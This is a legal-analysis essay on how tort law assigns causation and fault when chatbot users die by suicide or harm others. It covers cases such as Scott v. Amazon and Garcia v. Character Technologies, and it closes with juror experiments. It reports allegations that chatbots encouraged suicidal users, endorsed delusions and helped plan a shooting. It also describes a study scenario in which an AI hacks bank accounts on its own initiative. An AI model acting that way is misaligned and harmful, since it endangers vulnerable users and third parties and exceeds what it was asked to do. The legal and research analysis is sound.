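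Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes it. A developer could foresee that some suicidal user would act on a chatbot's encouragement, but not that a particular boy would do so on a particular night after a particular sentence. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, which favours the families, but no rule fixes how broadly to define the kind.

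The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, instead limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In its best-known illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing her the gun was careless because she might have shot someone, not because the gun was heavy, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

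Suppose a developer carelessly releases a chatbot that makes up court decisions. A lawyer relies on one, loses his job and later dies by suicide. The release was careless because it could lead to bad legal work and lost money, so his death probably falls outside the scope of the risk. Now suppose a developer was careless because its chatbot encourages suicidal users to kill themselves. If a user does so after such encouragement, the risk of that death is what made the conduct careless. A family that proves this kind of negligence has little left to prove about proximate cause, although it must still show that the encouragement made a difference.

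Harder cases lie between these two. Some families complain that a company made its chatbot seem too human. If the risk of that design was that users would become emotionally dependent, a court has to decide whether suicide is part of that risk or goes beyond it.

### Duty, and who decides

A negligence claim also requires a duty, which is a legal obligation to take care. The Washington Supreme Court's *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.* explains that foreseeability can bear both on whether a duty exists and on whether a particular harm falls within it. Judges decide the first question, and juries usually decide the second. A judge who treats suicide as a question of whether a duty exists can therefore end a case before a jury sees the transcripts.

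Courts often mix duty and causation. In *Webstad v. Stortini* (1996), a Washington appeal court held that people have no general duty to prevent another person's suicide, because suicide resembles an unforeseeable intervening act. The court used a point about causation to decide a question of duty. Even specialists can find it hard to tell which ground a court used. In *Scott*, the appeal court accepted that Amazon had a duty of care and rejected the claims for lack of proximate cause, but a post on a torts blog, *Washington Court allows claim against Amazon based on plaintiffs' decedent's suicide* (2026), reports that the claims failed on duty.

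### The older rule on suicide

For much of the last century, American courts treated suicide as a superseding cause as a matter of law, so a judge could dismiss the claim without a trial. An earlier post on the same blog, *Nevada Supreme Court abandons "suicide rule" and adopts proximate cause analysis* (2025), calls this the prevailing approach but says courts should give it up.

Washington adopted its version in *Arsnow v. Red Top Cab Co.* (1930). A taxi had badly injured Harvey Arsnow, who later died by suicide, and his widow sued the taxi company. The court held that the company could be liable only if Arsnow had acted in a delirium or frenzy that kept him from understanding what he was doing, or on an uncontrollable impulse that resulted from his injuries, and his widow could not prove either.

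The main reason for the rule was that suicide is a voluntary choice, and defendants are not usually liable for what other people choose to do to themselves. Moral disapproval of suicide also played a part. Justice Mungia, writing separately in *Scott*, also attributes the rule to Washington's old law on shared fault. Until 1974, plaintiffs there recovered nothing if they were even slightly to blame for their own injuries, so a claim over a deliberate suicide could not succeed. The state now reduces damages in proportion to the plaintiff's fault, and Mungia argues that this change removed the basis for the suicide rule.

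One exception courts made covers people in custody or in hospital, because a jailer or a psychiatric ward takes on the task of keeping them alive. That obligation would mean nothing if suicide ended liability. In *Hunt v. King County* (1971), for instance, a Washington appeal court rejected a hospital's argument that a patient's suicide attempt was a superseding cause, because the hospital had known of the risk.

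Other special relationships, such as that between a psychiatrist and a patient, can have the same effect, but courts have been reluctant to extend the list. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to professional help. A family might argue that a chatbot that has acted as a therapist for months is closer to a psychiatrist than to a shop. The developer could reply that it never accepted the user as a patient and has no power to keep him safe.

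A further exception applies when the defendant's conduct produced the mental state that led to the suicide, as the widow tried to prove in *Arsnow*. California's version comes from *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), which may matter a great deal in the coordinated cases against OpenAI. A careless defendant is liable if it caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to die, but not if the person understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself. Liability is easier to establish against a defendant who meant to cause serious distress.

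This exception fits some chatbot cases better than others. A user who died during a psychotic episode may well have lacked control, so his family could rely on the exception if they proved that the chatbot brought the episode on. A teenager who discussed his plans calmly for weeks looks more like someone who understood them, even if the chatbot's encouragement was much worse. Prior illness is also a stronger defence under *Tate* than under California's substantial-factor test, where an existing condition does not excuse a defendant whose negligence also contributed. Under *Tate*, the developer can argue that the illness, not the chatbot, took away the user's control. The family would have to show that the chatbot worsened the illness until he lost control, which would be hard to prove.

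### Scott v. Amazon

On 19 February 2026, the Washington Supreme Court refused to apply the old rule to the retailer Amazon. Four people aged 17 to 27 had died by suicide in 2020 and 2021 after buying a toxic chemical on its website, and their families sued for negligence.

The families alleged that the chemical had no legitimate household use at the purity Amazon sold, and that Amazon sold it to anyone without checking their age. They said the website also recommended a book of suicide instructions and other products that would help with an attempt, and that Amazon sent reminder emails to people who had looked at them. Parents had told Amazon about such deaths as early as 2018, and members of Congress had written to the company. The families also alleged that Amazon deleted reviews in which bereaved relatives warned other customers.

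The trial judge let the claims proceed, but the Court of Appeals reversed in 2024. It accepted that Amazon had to take reasonable care but, relying on *Arsnow*, held that a seller is not liable for a buyer's suicide unless the two have a special relationship or the seller's negligence made the act involuntary. It found that the families could not establish either.

The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Because Amazon was asking for dismissal before any evidence, the justices had to assume that the families' allegations were true. They explained that *Arsnow* did not decide the case because suicide was not a reasonable risk of the careless driving there. In *Hunt*, by contrast, the hospital had a duty to guard against a suicide attempt because it already knew that the patient might make one. The families alleged that Amazon also knew of the danger before it sold the chemical to their relatives.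 On those alleged facts, the court could not rule that the suicides were a superseding cause.

This reasoning is close to the *Restatement*'s test. People drive carefully to avoid collisions, and the later suicide of an injured passenger or pedestrian is a remote result of one. But if selling a lethal chemical to the public is careless because some buyers will use it for suicide, then suicide is the main risk.

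On negligence, the court held that everyone in Washington must take reasonable care to avoid the foreseeable consequences of their acts. A jury must decide whether suicide was a foreseeable consequence of these sales. Amazon objected that the danger was obvious and that the buyers had misused a product that was not defective. It also argued that there was no principled way to decide how many reports of misuse should oblige a shop to stop selling something. The justices replied that possible misuse does not remove the duty, although Amazon could still raise misuse as a defence later.

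The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest, because the majority wrote that *Arsnow* "does not control here" but did not overrule it. Mungia would have overruled it, reasoning that people who end their lives act under unbearable pain, so their decision is not voluntary in the legal sense. Another justice agreed that suicide should not always count as a superseding cause, but did not want a rule that it never does, and would have let the jury decide in each case.

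The majority did not discuss whether the four could have bought the chemical elsewhere. Mungia mentioned other sellers only to show what Amazon knew. Two other shopping sites had stopped selling the chemical in 2019 and 2020, and one of Amazon's suppliers later withdrew it too. When the case returns to the trial court, Amazon can still argue that the four would have bought the chemical elsewhere. This argument concerns factual causation, and the withdrawals would make it harder to win because they left buyers with fewer alternatives.

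*Scott* helps families suing chatbot developers on what the defendant knew, but helps them less in showing that it was careless. Amazon allegedly knew that some buyers were suicidal, but nothing in the opinion suggests that it knew what these four intended. A chatbot developer may have received the user's own statement that he wanted to die. The families in *Scott* say that the chemical had no ordinary use at home, so selling it to the public at all may be careless. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for ordinary purposes, so a family suing a developer has to point to something more specific, such as the way the chatbot replies to people in crisis.

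### The rulings before and after Scott

Three weeks after *Scott*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, followed it in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026) and revived the claims of two more families whose children had bought the same chemical. The court held that, on the facts alleged, buying the product in order to die did not break the chain of causation.

One family argues that a proper warning about the chemical's effects would have deterred their daughter. The Ninth Circuit treated this as a question of fact, and a family suing over missing warnings on a chatbot would face the same question. The court marked its decision as non-precedential, so other courts do not have to follow it.

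The Nevada Supreme Court had considered the suicide rule the year before, in *Bourne v. Valdes* (June 2025). A doctor argued that his patient's suicide was a complete defence to a malpractice claim, and a trial judge agreed. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the ordinary law of malpractice applies, including its requirement of proximate cause. The doctor had cited many decisions to show that the suicide rule was nearly universal, but the court found that only three of them concerned malpractice.

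*Bourne* supports chatbot plaintiffs less strongly than *Scott* does. *Bourne* involved a doctor, who takes on the care of a particular patient, and many courts that keep the suicide rule already make an exception for such relationships. Amazon, the defendant in *Scott*, had no such relationship with its customers. Together, the decisions suggest that courts are becoming more willing to let juries consider suicide cases, but many states still keep the rule.

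### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first prominent ruling on a chatbot and a suicide came from Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. She also sued the company's founders and Google.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises a mother's account of her son Sewell's death. He began using the company's chatbot app in April 2023 and within a few months could not go a day without it. He withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. His parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and told a *Game of Thrones*-based character that he could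 "come home" to her. The character urged him to, and he died shortly afterwards.

If this account is accurate, his mental health declined after he started using the app, which would make it harder to argue that prior vulnerability caused his death. Whether the suicide was foreseeable is a more difficult question. Read alone, the words "come home" do not indicate suicide. They may do so when read with an earlier exchange in which Sewell promised the character that he would keep living and asked it not to hurt itself either. A court would have to decide whether a careful developer should have designed the app to consider such messages together.

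Conway's order of 21 May 2025 let most of the case proceed, including the claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability, but dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she held Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care, and noted many allegations that the defendants knew of the danger. The older alleged warnings included Google employees' concerns that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, and Google's refusal to release an earlier chatbot that the founders had built there.

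The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred all the claims. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. But she treated the app as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in its design, and not from ideas or expressions within it. This limits which exposure counts towards causation. Garcia would have had to show that design features, such as characters who insist that they are real people, contributed to her son's death, and not just that he was influenced by a story he could also have met in a novel. Conway thought the design and the content were connected, since the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

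The order did not establish that the app caused Sewell's death, because Conway, like the justices in *Scott*, had to take the complaint as true. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal early (George Mason University, *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026), so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The agreement in principle also covered similar suits by other families (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so the agreement is weak evidence of who would have won on causation.

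### When the user harms someone else

The suicide rule does not apply directly when a user attacks another person, because the victim did not choose the harm. Developers can argue instead that the user's crime was a superseding cause. Courts usually ask whether the crime was foreseeable, so the case depends on what the developer knew or should have known.

The killing of Suzanne Adams raises both problems. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was conspiring against him. His estate is suing in a separate federal case, *Lyons*. In the Adams case, OpenAI could argue that Soelberg's crime broke the chain of causation. In *Lyons*, it could argue the same about his suicide. His estate might reply that he was too psychotic to act voluntarily, the exception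 recognised in *Arsnow*. No court appears to have decided either point. Judge Seeborg's April 2026 ruling in *Lyons* dealt only with that case's overlap with the state cases.

A supplier can sometimes be liable for a customer's crime. In *Bernethy v. Walt Failor's* (1982), a Washington case that Mungia cites, a gun shop owner handed a gun and ammunition to a visibly drunk man, who left at once and shot someone. The state's supreme court held that the owner could be liable because he should have seen that the man was likely to use the gun dangerously. Soelberg's case would be similar if his messages made his delusions about his mother as plain as the customer's drunkenness. But the shop owner saw the man in person, while ChatGPT can answer a user without anyone at OpenAI reading the conversation.

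That difference is central to a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and wounded six in April 2025. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, on the place, time and weapon, according to Fortune (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, the widow of a victim, sued OpenAI in May 2026, and the company denied wrongdoing.

According to CyberScoop, her complaint claims that hundreds of chats, taken "cumulatively", gave reason for concern that Ikner planned to cause harm, possibly at the university. The complaint adds that ChatGPT could recall earlier conversations, so OpenAI should have been able to connect the signs. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it had no way to learn of the attack beforehand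 and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped it.

The first argument concerns foreseeability. If each question looked innocent alone, as a question about a building's busiest hours might, Joshi needs to show that a careful developer would have examined them together. The second concerns duty. American law rarely requires people to warn others about a third person's plans, though there are exceptions. California, for example, requires therapists to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. Joshi can reply that she alleges ChatGPT helped with the planning, in addition to the failure to warn. Someone who assists a crime is in a weaker legal position than a bystander who fails to report it.

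The distinction also changes the comparison a court would make. If the wrong was that ChatGPT helped, the comparison is with a chatbot that declined, and OpenAI can argue that the student would have found the same facts elsewhere. The suit also alleges that OpenAI should have built in a way to let someone know that police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. On that claim, the comparison is with a version that raised the alarm, and Joshi would have to show that a reviewer would have seen the alert and that police would have acted on it in time. Free speech could again affect which comparison matters. Joshi has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If it did protect ChatGPT's answers, she might be left with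 only the claim about the missing alert, which depends on a longer chain of causes.

The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting may be stronger on foreseeability. The victims allege that OpenAI's safety team wanted to report the attacker's account. If they prove this, the company could hardly say that nobody there had seen a danger, although it could still dispute whether it had a duty to act. OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss those cases too, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026).

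### Too many causes, or a harm announced in advance

People who want to keep a strict limit on liability often point out that suicide has many causes. A death may follow years of depression, a lost job, a divorce and a bad night's sleep, so holding one company liable can seem arbitrary. This is a weak argument about factual causation, because the law accepts that several things can each be a cause of one death. It is a better argument for limiting liability. Unkind or careless acts contribute to many suicides, and if every contributor were liable, families could sue former partners, teachers and employers.

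The usual answer is that other parts of negligence law already protect most of those people from liability. Leaving a partner breaks no duty of care, however foreseeable the distress. A strict rule that suicide ends liability is needed only to protect defendants who were careless, and it is hard to see why they should have special protection. Still, once a jury has read a dead teenager's messages, hindsight may make almost any reply from the chatbot look careless. That risk is a better reason for clear standards for chatbots than for a rule that ignores what the chatbot wrote.

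A foreseeability test can also affect what companies choose to find out. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, but warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A company that counts its suicidal users creates evidence that it could foresee a suicide. Courts can reduce the incentive to avoid investigating by asking what a careful company would have known, so that ignorance is no defence, but plaintiffs may then struggle to prove what an investigation would have found. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or independent experts also need to check how developers study and reduce risks before harm occurs.

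The families' best argument is that a harm is foreseeable when the user has announced it. Most defendants in the older cases had no access to the dead person's thoughts. The taxi company, for example, had no way to know what Harvey Arsnow would do. A chatbot developer, by contrast, may hold a written record of the user's intentions. In the Raine case, OpenAI's systems had allegedly classified hundreds of messages as self-harm content.

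A harm can be foreseeable without being probable in each case, so suicide can be a foreseeable risk even though few people who write such messages go on to attempt it. Suppose that each week 10,000 users tell a chatbot that they want to die, and 20 of them attempt suicide within days. The chance for any one user is only 0.2%, but the company can expect about 20 attempts a week. A reasonable company would take care over its replies to all 10,000, since it can't tell which 20 are in the greatest danger.

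A better objection is that only the software, not a person, received the messages. It is unsettled whether a company knows what its systems have processed, but foreseeability also covers what the company should have known. A developer that has built a classifier to detect suicidal messages has already recognised the risk. The objection is stronger when the user's meaning is spread across months of conversation or hidden in a phrase like "come home".

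Even a clear announcement of suicidal intent helps the family show only that the death was foreseeable, not that the chatbot caused it. If the user described a firm plan before the chatbot wrote anything harmful, the plan is evidence that he might have carried it out whatever the reply. If the chatbot introduced the idea, as Mathias Habib's family alleges, its influence is easier to believe, but the developer had less warning about that user. A family's case would be strongest if the record showed that the user had said he was suicidal but was still undecided, and that the chatbot's reply then pushed him towards the attempt.

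## Dividing responsibility among developer, user and others

If a family proves that a chatbot's replies contributed to a foreseeable suicide, jurors must then decide how much the developer should pay. They put a sum on the harm the developer caused, and then they may divide that sum among everyone at fault, including the user. The user's vulnerability affects these two decisions differently.

### Susceptible users and existing illnesses

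The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3928. Unusually Susceptible Plaintiff* (2025) requires jurors to award full compensation for the harm a defendant caused, "even if a normally healthy person would not have suffered similar injury". In a 1954 case against a transit company, a California court wrote that a wrongdoer "takes the person he injures as he finds him".

A companion instruction, CACI No. 3927, covers people who were already ill. Jurors may compensate them only for the extent to which the defendant made their existing condition worse.

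Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot carelessly endorses the delusions of a user named Mia. Her mother has bipolar disorder, but Mia has never been ill herself. The conversations bring on her first manic episode, which costs her $200,000 in hospital bills, lost wages and distress. The developer owes her the whole $200,000, even though a user without her family history would only have lost some sleep.

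Tom has had psychotic episodes for years, and his illness already costs him $30,000 a year. The chatbot makes the illness worse, which raises the cost to $50,000 a year for three years. The developer owes him the extra $20,000 a year, or $60,000 in all, not the full $150,000. If his illness would have got worse anyway and cost him $40,000 a year, the developer owes only $10,000 a year, or $30,000 in all.

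Tom's award is the money value of the harm the chatbot added, so the two sides will argue about how he would have fared without it. The developer could make a similar argument about Mia. If she would have had the same episode two years later anyway, the chatbot only brought her loss forward, and the developer might owe less.

Both rules apply to many claimants. A man with long-standing depression who attempts suicide after a chatbot encourages him can recover full damages for his injuries from the attempt, even if a healthier person would have ignored the chatbot, but he cannot recover damages for the depression he already had.

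Few people know how their illness would have affected them without the defendant's conduct, so jurors may be unable to separate the harm from the illness from the harm the defendant added. In *Newbury v. Vogel* (1963), the Colorado Supreme Court held that when jurors cannot separate the two, the defendant must pay for all of the harm. Such a rule would matter a great deal in psychiatric cases.

The usual defence of the rule on susceptible claimants is that someone has to bear the loss, and a careless defendant has a weaker claim to be spared than the person it injured. The rule may seem unfair to a developer that could not see a user's frailty, but this defence is stronger for chatbots than for cars. A driver is unlucky to hit someone with brittle bones, whereas a company with hundreds of millions of users can be certain that many of them are vulnerable.

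However, the rule helps only claimants who have proved causation, which a strict doubling rule makes harder for vulnerable people.

### Shares of cause and shares of fault

When several parties may have been careless, jurors compare their negligence. On the model form in the New Mexico Supreme Court's *UJI 13-302F NMRA* (2025), they assign each listed person a percentage of negligence, and the percentages must total 100%. By contrast, causal shares in the component-cause model can total more than 100%. Those of an illness and a chatbot, for example, can add up to 200%.

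The two kinds of share differ because fault requires careless conduct as well as causation. Tom's illness may have been necessary for everything that happened to him, but an illness cannot be careless, so it gets no share of the fault. A friend who innocently recommended the chatbot gets none either. If the developer was the only careless party, it bears 100% of the fault and pays Tom the whole $60,000.

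### What a claimant loses by being partly at fault

American states have different rules for claimants who were themselves careless, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026). Under pure comparative fault, which California uses, a claimant who is 30% at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $70,000. Many other states also reduce damages by the claimant's share of fault, but award nothing once that share reaches a threshold of 50% or 51%. A few, including Maryland, keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which even 1% of the fault defeats the claim.

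States also differ on what happens when one defendant cannot pay. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them. Some states compromise by making a defendant jointly liable only if it bears most of the fault.

As an invented example, suppose that jurors value a user's harm at $100,000. They assign 50% of the fault to the user, 30% to the developer, and 20% to a bankrupt company that built an app on the developer's model. The user would collect these amounts:

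| Rule on the user's own fault | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| No recovery at 51% or more | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| No recovery at 50% or more | $0 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

If the jurors had put the user's fault at 49%, he could have recovered $51,000 in a state with a 50% threshold and joint liability. One percentage point would therefore decide whether he could recover $51,000 or nothing, though nobody can measure fault that precisely.

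In Californian negligence cases, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of losses like grief. Parents who sue over a teenager's death usually claim mostly for losses like grief, so the developer saves money with every percentage point of fault that jurors assign to someone else. Justia summarises a Californian case in which the defendants complained that jurors had not been allowed to assign fault to a student who ran into the injured claimant. The appeal court ordered a new trial to divide the fault between that student and a teacher. Chatbot developers will probably ask jurors to consider the fault of parents, therapists and rival companies.

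### Whether a suicidal or delusional user is at fault

All these rules depend on whether the user was at fault, meaning that they failed to take reasonable care of themselves. Courts compare a child with a careful child of the same age and experience, so jurors would not hold a 16-year-old to an adult's standard. The law is less settled for mentally ill adults. Courts usually hold them to the ordinary standard when they injure someone else, but many make allowances when the mentally ill person is the one injured.

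Some courts ignore a suicidal person's conduct if the defendant had a duty to prevent it. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let hospital staff blame a suicidal patient for injuring herself in their care. Families could argue that the same should apply when a developer's fault was letting its chatbot encourage suicide. The developer could reply that it never took charge of the user, as it could under the suicide rule.

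If jurors do count the user's conduct, the effect depends on state law. Under pure comparative fault, the user's share of the blame for the suicide reduces the family's award. Under a 50% threshold, the family gets nothing if jurors see the suicide as mainly the user's own decision, much as under the old suicide rule. Under contributory negligence, the family loses if jurors think the user was even slightly to blame.

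OpenAI's misuse argument in the Raine case could therefore reduce the damages by a percentage instead of defeating the claim entirely. The argument would be strongest for things a user did while thinking clearly, such as deliberately getting round a safeguard, and much weaker for things done because of a delusion. If a chatbot tells a man that his medication is poison and he stops taking it, his decision is the harmful result one would expect from the chatbot's fault. Reducing his award because of that decision would leave him bearing part of the loss that the defect caused.

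When a deluded user attacks someone else, the victim has usually done nothing wrong, so the amount the victim can collect depends on the rules for dividing liability between defendants rather than on the thresholds. If jurors value the victim's injuries at $1 million and assign 80% of the fault to the user, who has no money, and 20% to the developer, the victim collects $200,000 under several liability and $1 million under joint liability.

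### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury considered whether social media had worsened a young woman's existing difficulties. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as Kaley or K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six. Sources differ on whether she joined Instagram at nine (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*) or at 11 (Michigan Public, 2026, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*). She argued that features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay had addicted her to the apps, and that the addiction had worsened her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

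Yuan reports in *Meta, YouTube must pay $6m in Calif. damages over youth's mental health* (2026) that Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, blamed her problems mainly on divorce and verbal abuse in her family, conflicts with relatives, and trouble at school and with her peers. Her medical records also indicated physical abuse, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. YouTube added that she had averaged about a minute a day on its short videos, the part of the site with infinite scrolling.

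Kaley testified that she withdrew from friends and family as she used the apps more, and that she would run to the bathroom at school to check how many likes her posts had received. Her lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents about attracting children and keeping them on the app.

A federal law, Section 230, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so jurors had to disregard the content she had seen and consider only the design. Meta had argued before the trial that the content was what harmed her. In a pretrial order, the Los Angeles Superior Court (2026) let Meta make this argument to the jury but refused to dismiss the case. Judge Carolyn Kuhl relied on earlier decisions that a company is not immune merely because the claim would not have arisen without other people's posts. The feed and the posts could both be causes, even though an endless feed without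 posts would harm nobody.

Kuhl had also allowed ten of the plaintiffs' experts to testify in these cases, although she found that many of the studies they relied on were correlational, according to *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025).

Jurors found, on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, that the company had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram and that its negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. They reached the same conclusions about YouTube, by ten votes to two according to her lawyers. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and, because they found malice, oppression or fraud, another $3 million to punish the companies. They assigned 70% of both sums to Meta and 30% to YouTube, so Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million.

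Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that Kuhl denied the companies' requests for a new trial on 9 June. She also refused to set the verdict aside. She held that a reasonable jury could find from the evidence that Instagram's design was a substantial factor, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from the plaintiff's lawyers. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reports that she also held that neither Section 230 nor the constitutional protection of speech shielded the companies. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The appeals still appear to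 be pending in early December.

### What the verdict means for chatbot cases

The verdict is somewhat encouraging for the families suing OpenAI in California. Jurors accepted that a product's design had harmed someone who had several other plausible reasons to be depressed and no therapist's note identifying the product as a cause. Negligence law did not require them to find that the design was the only cause, a point that a lawyers' analysis from Thomson Reuters (2026) calls easy to overlook. Courts have also dealt with rival explanations before. Bloomberg Law's *Causation in Social Media Torts Won't Flummox Courts* (2026) points out that many plaintiffs in tobacco cases had existing conditions and other risk factors.

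But a jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and an appeal court could overturn this one. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, from the American think tank AEI, objects that the plaintiff's lawyers avoided Section 230 and free-speech protections by treating the apps as defective goods. If an appeal court agrees, chatbot plaintiffs who rely on the same distinction between design and content could also struggle.

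Families suing OpenAI may have less need to separate a product's design from its content, however. Instagram shows posts that other people wrote, while ChatGPT composes its own replies, so OpenAI has a weaker claim to protection under Section 230. If jurors may consider those replies, a family has evidence that K.G.M. could not use. But if a judge treats the replies as protected speech, the family has to rely on design features, as in *Garcia*.

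The harm was also different. Kaley described problems that had built up over years, and she was alive to testify about them. In a suicide case, the developer can argue that the user's final act ended its liability or that he was partly at fault, and a jury may be harder on an adult than on someone who started using an app as a small child. The verdict also offers little guidance on the argument that a user would have found similar material elsewhere, because the companies, according to press accounts, relied mainly on Kaley's troubled home life.

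### Experiments on cause and blame

Real verdicts do not show how jurors would have divided responsibility if one fact had been different, so researchers have used invented cases. For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five studies with people in Britain and the United States. They mention the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, but their scenarios are about a bank. In the basic version, a man asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack into people's accounts.

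Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far each party caused the loss and how likely the loss would have been without that party's contribution. They also rated blame and foreseeability. In the first study, 50 people gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the loss and Brown 42. The effect size (the average gap divided by how much the gap varied between people) was 0.78, which is fairly large. In a second study of about 160 people, those who read that Brown had ordered the AI to hack the bank gave him 82 and the AI 62, an effect size of 0.52.

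A third study, with 160 people, reversed the roles, so it is the closest to a case of a chatbot encouraging a user. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did so, participants gave him 84 and the AI 56. When it told him only to make money quickly and the hacking was his idea, they gave him 93 and the AI 27. Jurors might similarly regard a suicidal user as the main cause of his death even if a chatbot urged him on. But Brown was not ill, and he hurt other people for money. Carro and Lagnado think participants assign less causation to a party that seems to lack autonomy, so jurors might be more lenient towards a user who was delusional, though the studies did not test this.

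In the fourth study, 159 people also rated the developer. In one version, the developer released the AI despite tests showing that it could help attack banks, and in the other, the developer had not tested it enough.

| Average rating for causing the loss | User | AI | Developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hacking; developer ignored its tests | 86 | 54 | 78 | 218 |
| User asked only for money; developer tested too little | 38 | 73 | 82 | 193 |

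In the second version, participants rated the developer as far more of a cause than the user (effect size 1.53). Including the developer also seems to have lowered the user's rating, which had been 51 in the earlier study without one, while the AI's rating did not change significantly. In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. The user's rating then fell to 25, although his actions were the same.

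A court cannot hold an AI system liable, so jurors who blame one have to assign that blame to another party. To study how they do this, Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans with university degrees act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents that had cost someone $100,000. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. They then divided it again after learning that the AI could not bear any.

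About 36% of them blamed the AI in at least one case. Three participants who had all given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI show what could happen next:

| Second division | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes over the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| The company's share falls | 25% | 30% | 45% |

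Under comparative fault, the victim would be entitled to $90,000 after the first of these divisions and $75,000 after the last. Of the 97 divisions that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) had some of its share moved to the victim, the user or both, instead of all of it going to the company. Much of this increase was in proportion to existing shares, but in 26 of the 95 cases the researchers could check (27%), the victim or user gained more than a proportional amount.

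The 27% may overestimate how often removing the AI shifts blame, because people who answer the same question twice often give slightly different numbers. The study had no group that divided the fault again with the AI still on the list, so it cannot show how much of the change came from this inconsistency.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether people would adjust the fault to get the victim more money. They randomly assigned participants to learn about different liability rules and gave them a calculator that showed who would pay what. Learning about a rule with a threshold raised the share of outcomes on the victim's side of it by 3.9 percentage points (plausible range 0.3 to 7.6), but no single rule had a statistically significant effect. Only 10 of 258 divisions of fault crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned only about rules without one. Still, one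 participant cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49% while giving the same reasons as before, and another raised a company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%.

One of the accidents involved a vulnerable victim, a man with a kidney condition who ignored an AI's warning to see a doctor and followed a friend's advice to fast. Participants assigned him 64% of the fault on average, enough to bar him from recovering any damages in a state with a fault threshold. This is weak evidence of how they would treat a vulnerable chatbot user, because the AI's diet plan had not harmed him and he had been told of the danger.

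Based on these results, Nguyen and colleagues propose joint liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. A victim could then collect from the company even if jurors had shifted some of its blame to a user who couldn't pay. This would help someone attacked by a deluded user, but it would do much less for a suicidal user, who is also the victim, because any fault jurors shift to him reduces his own award.

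### What the percentages measure

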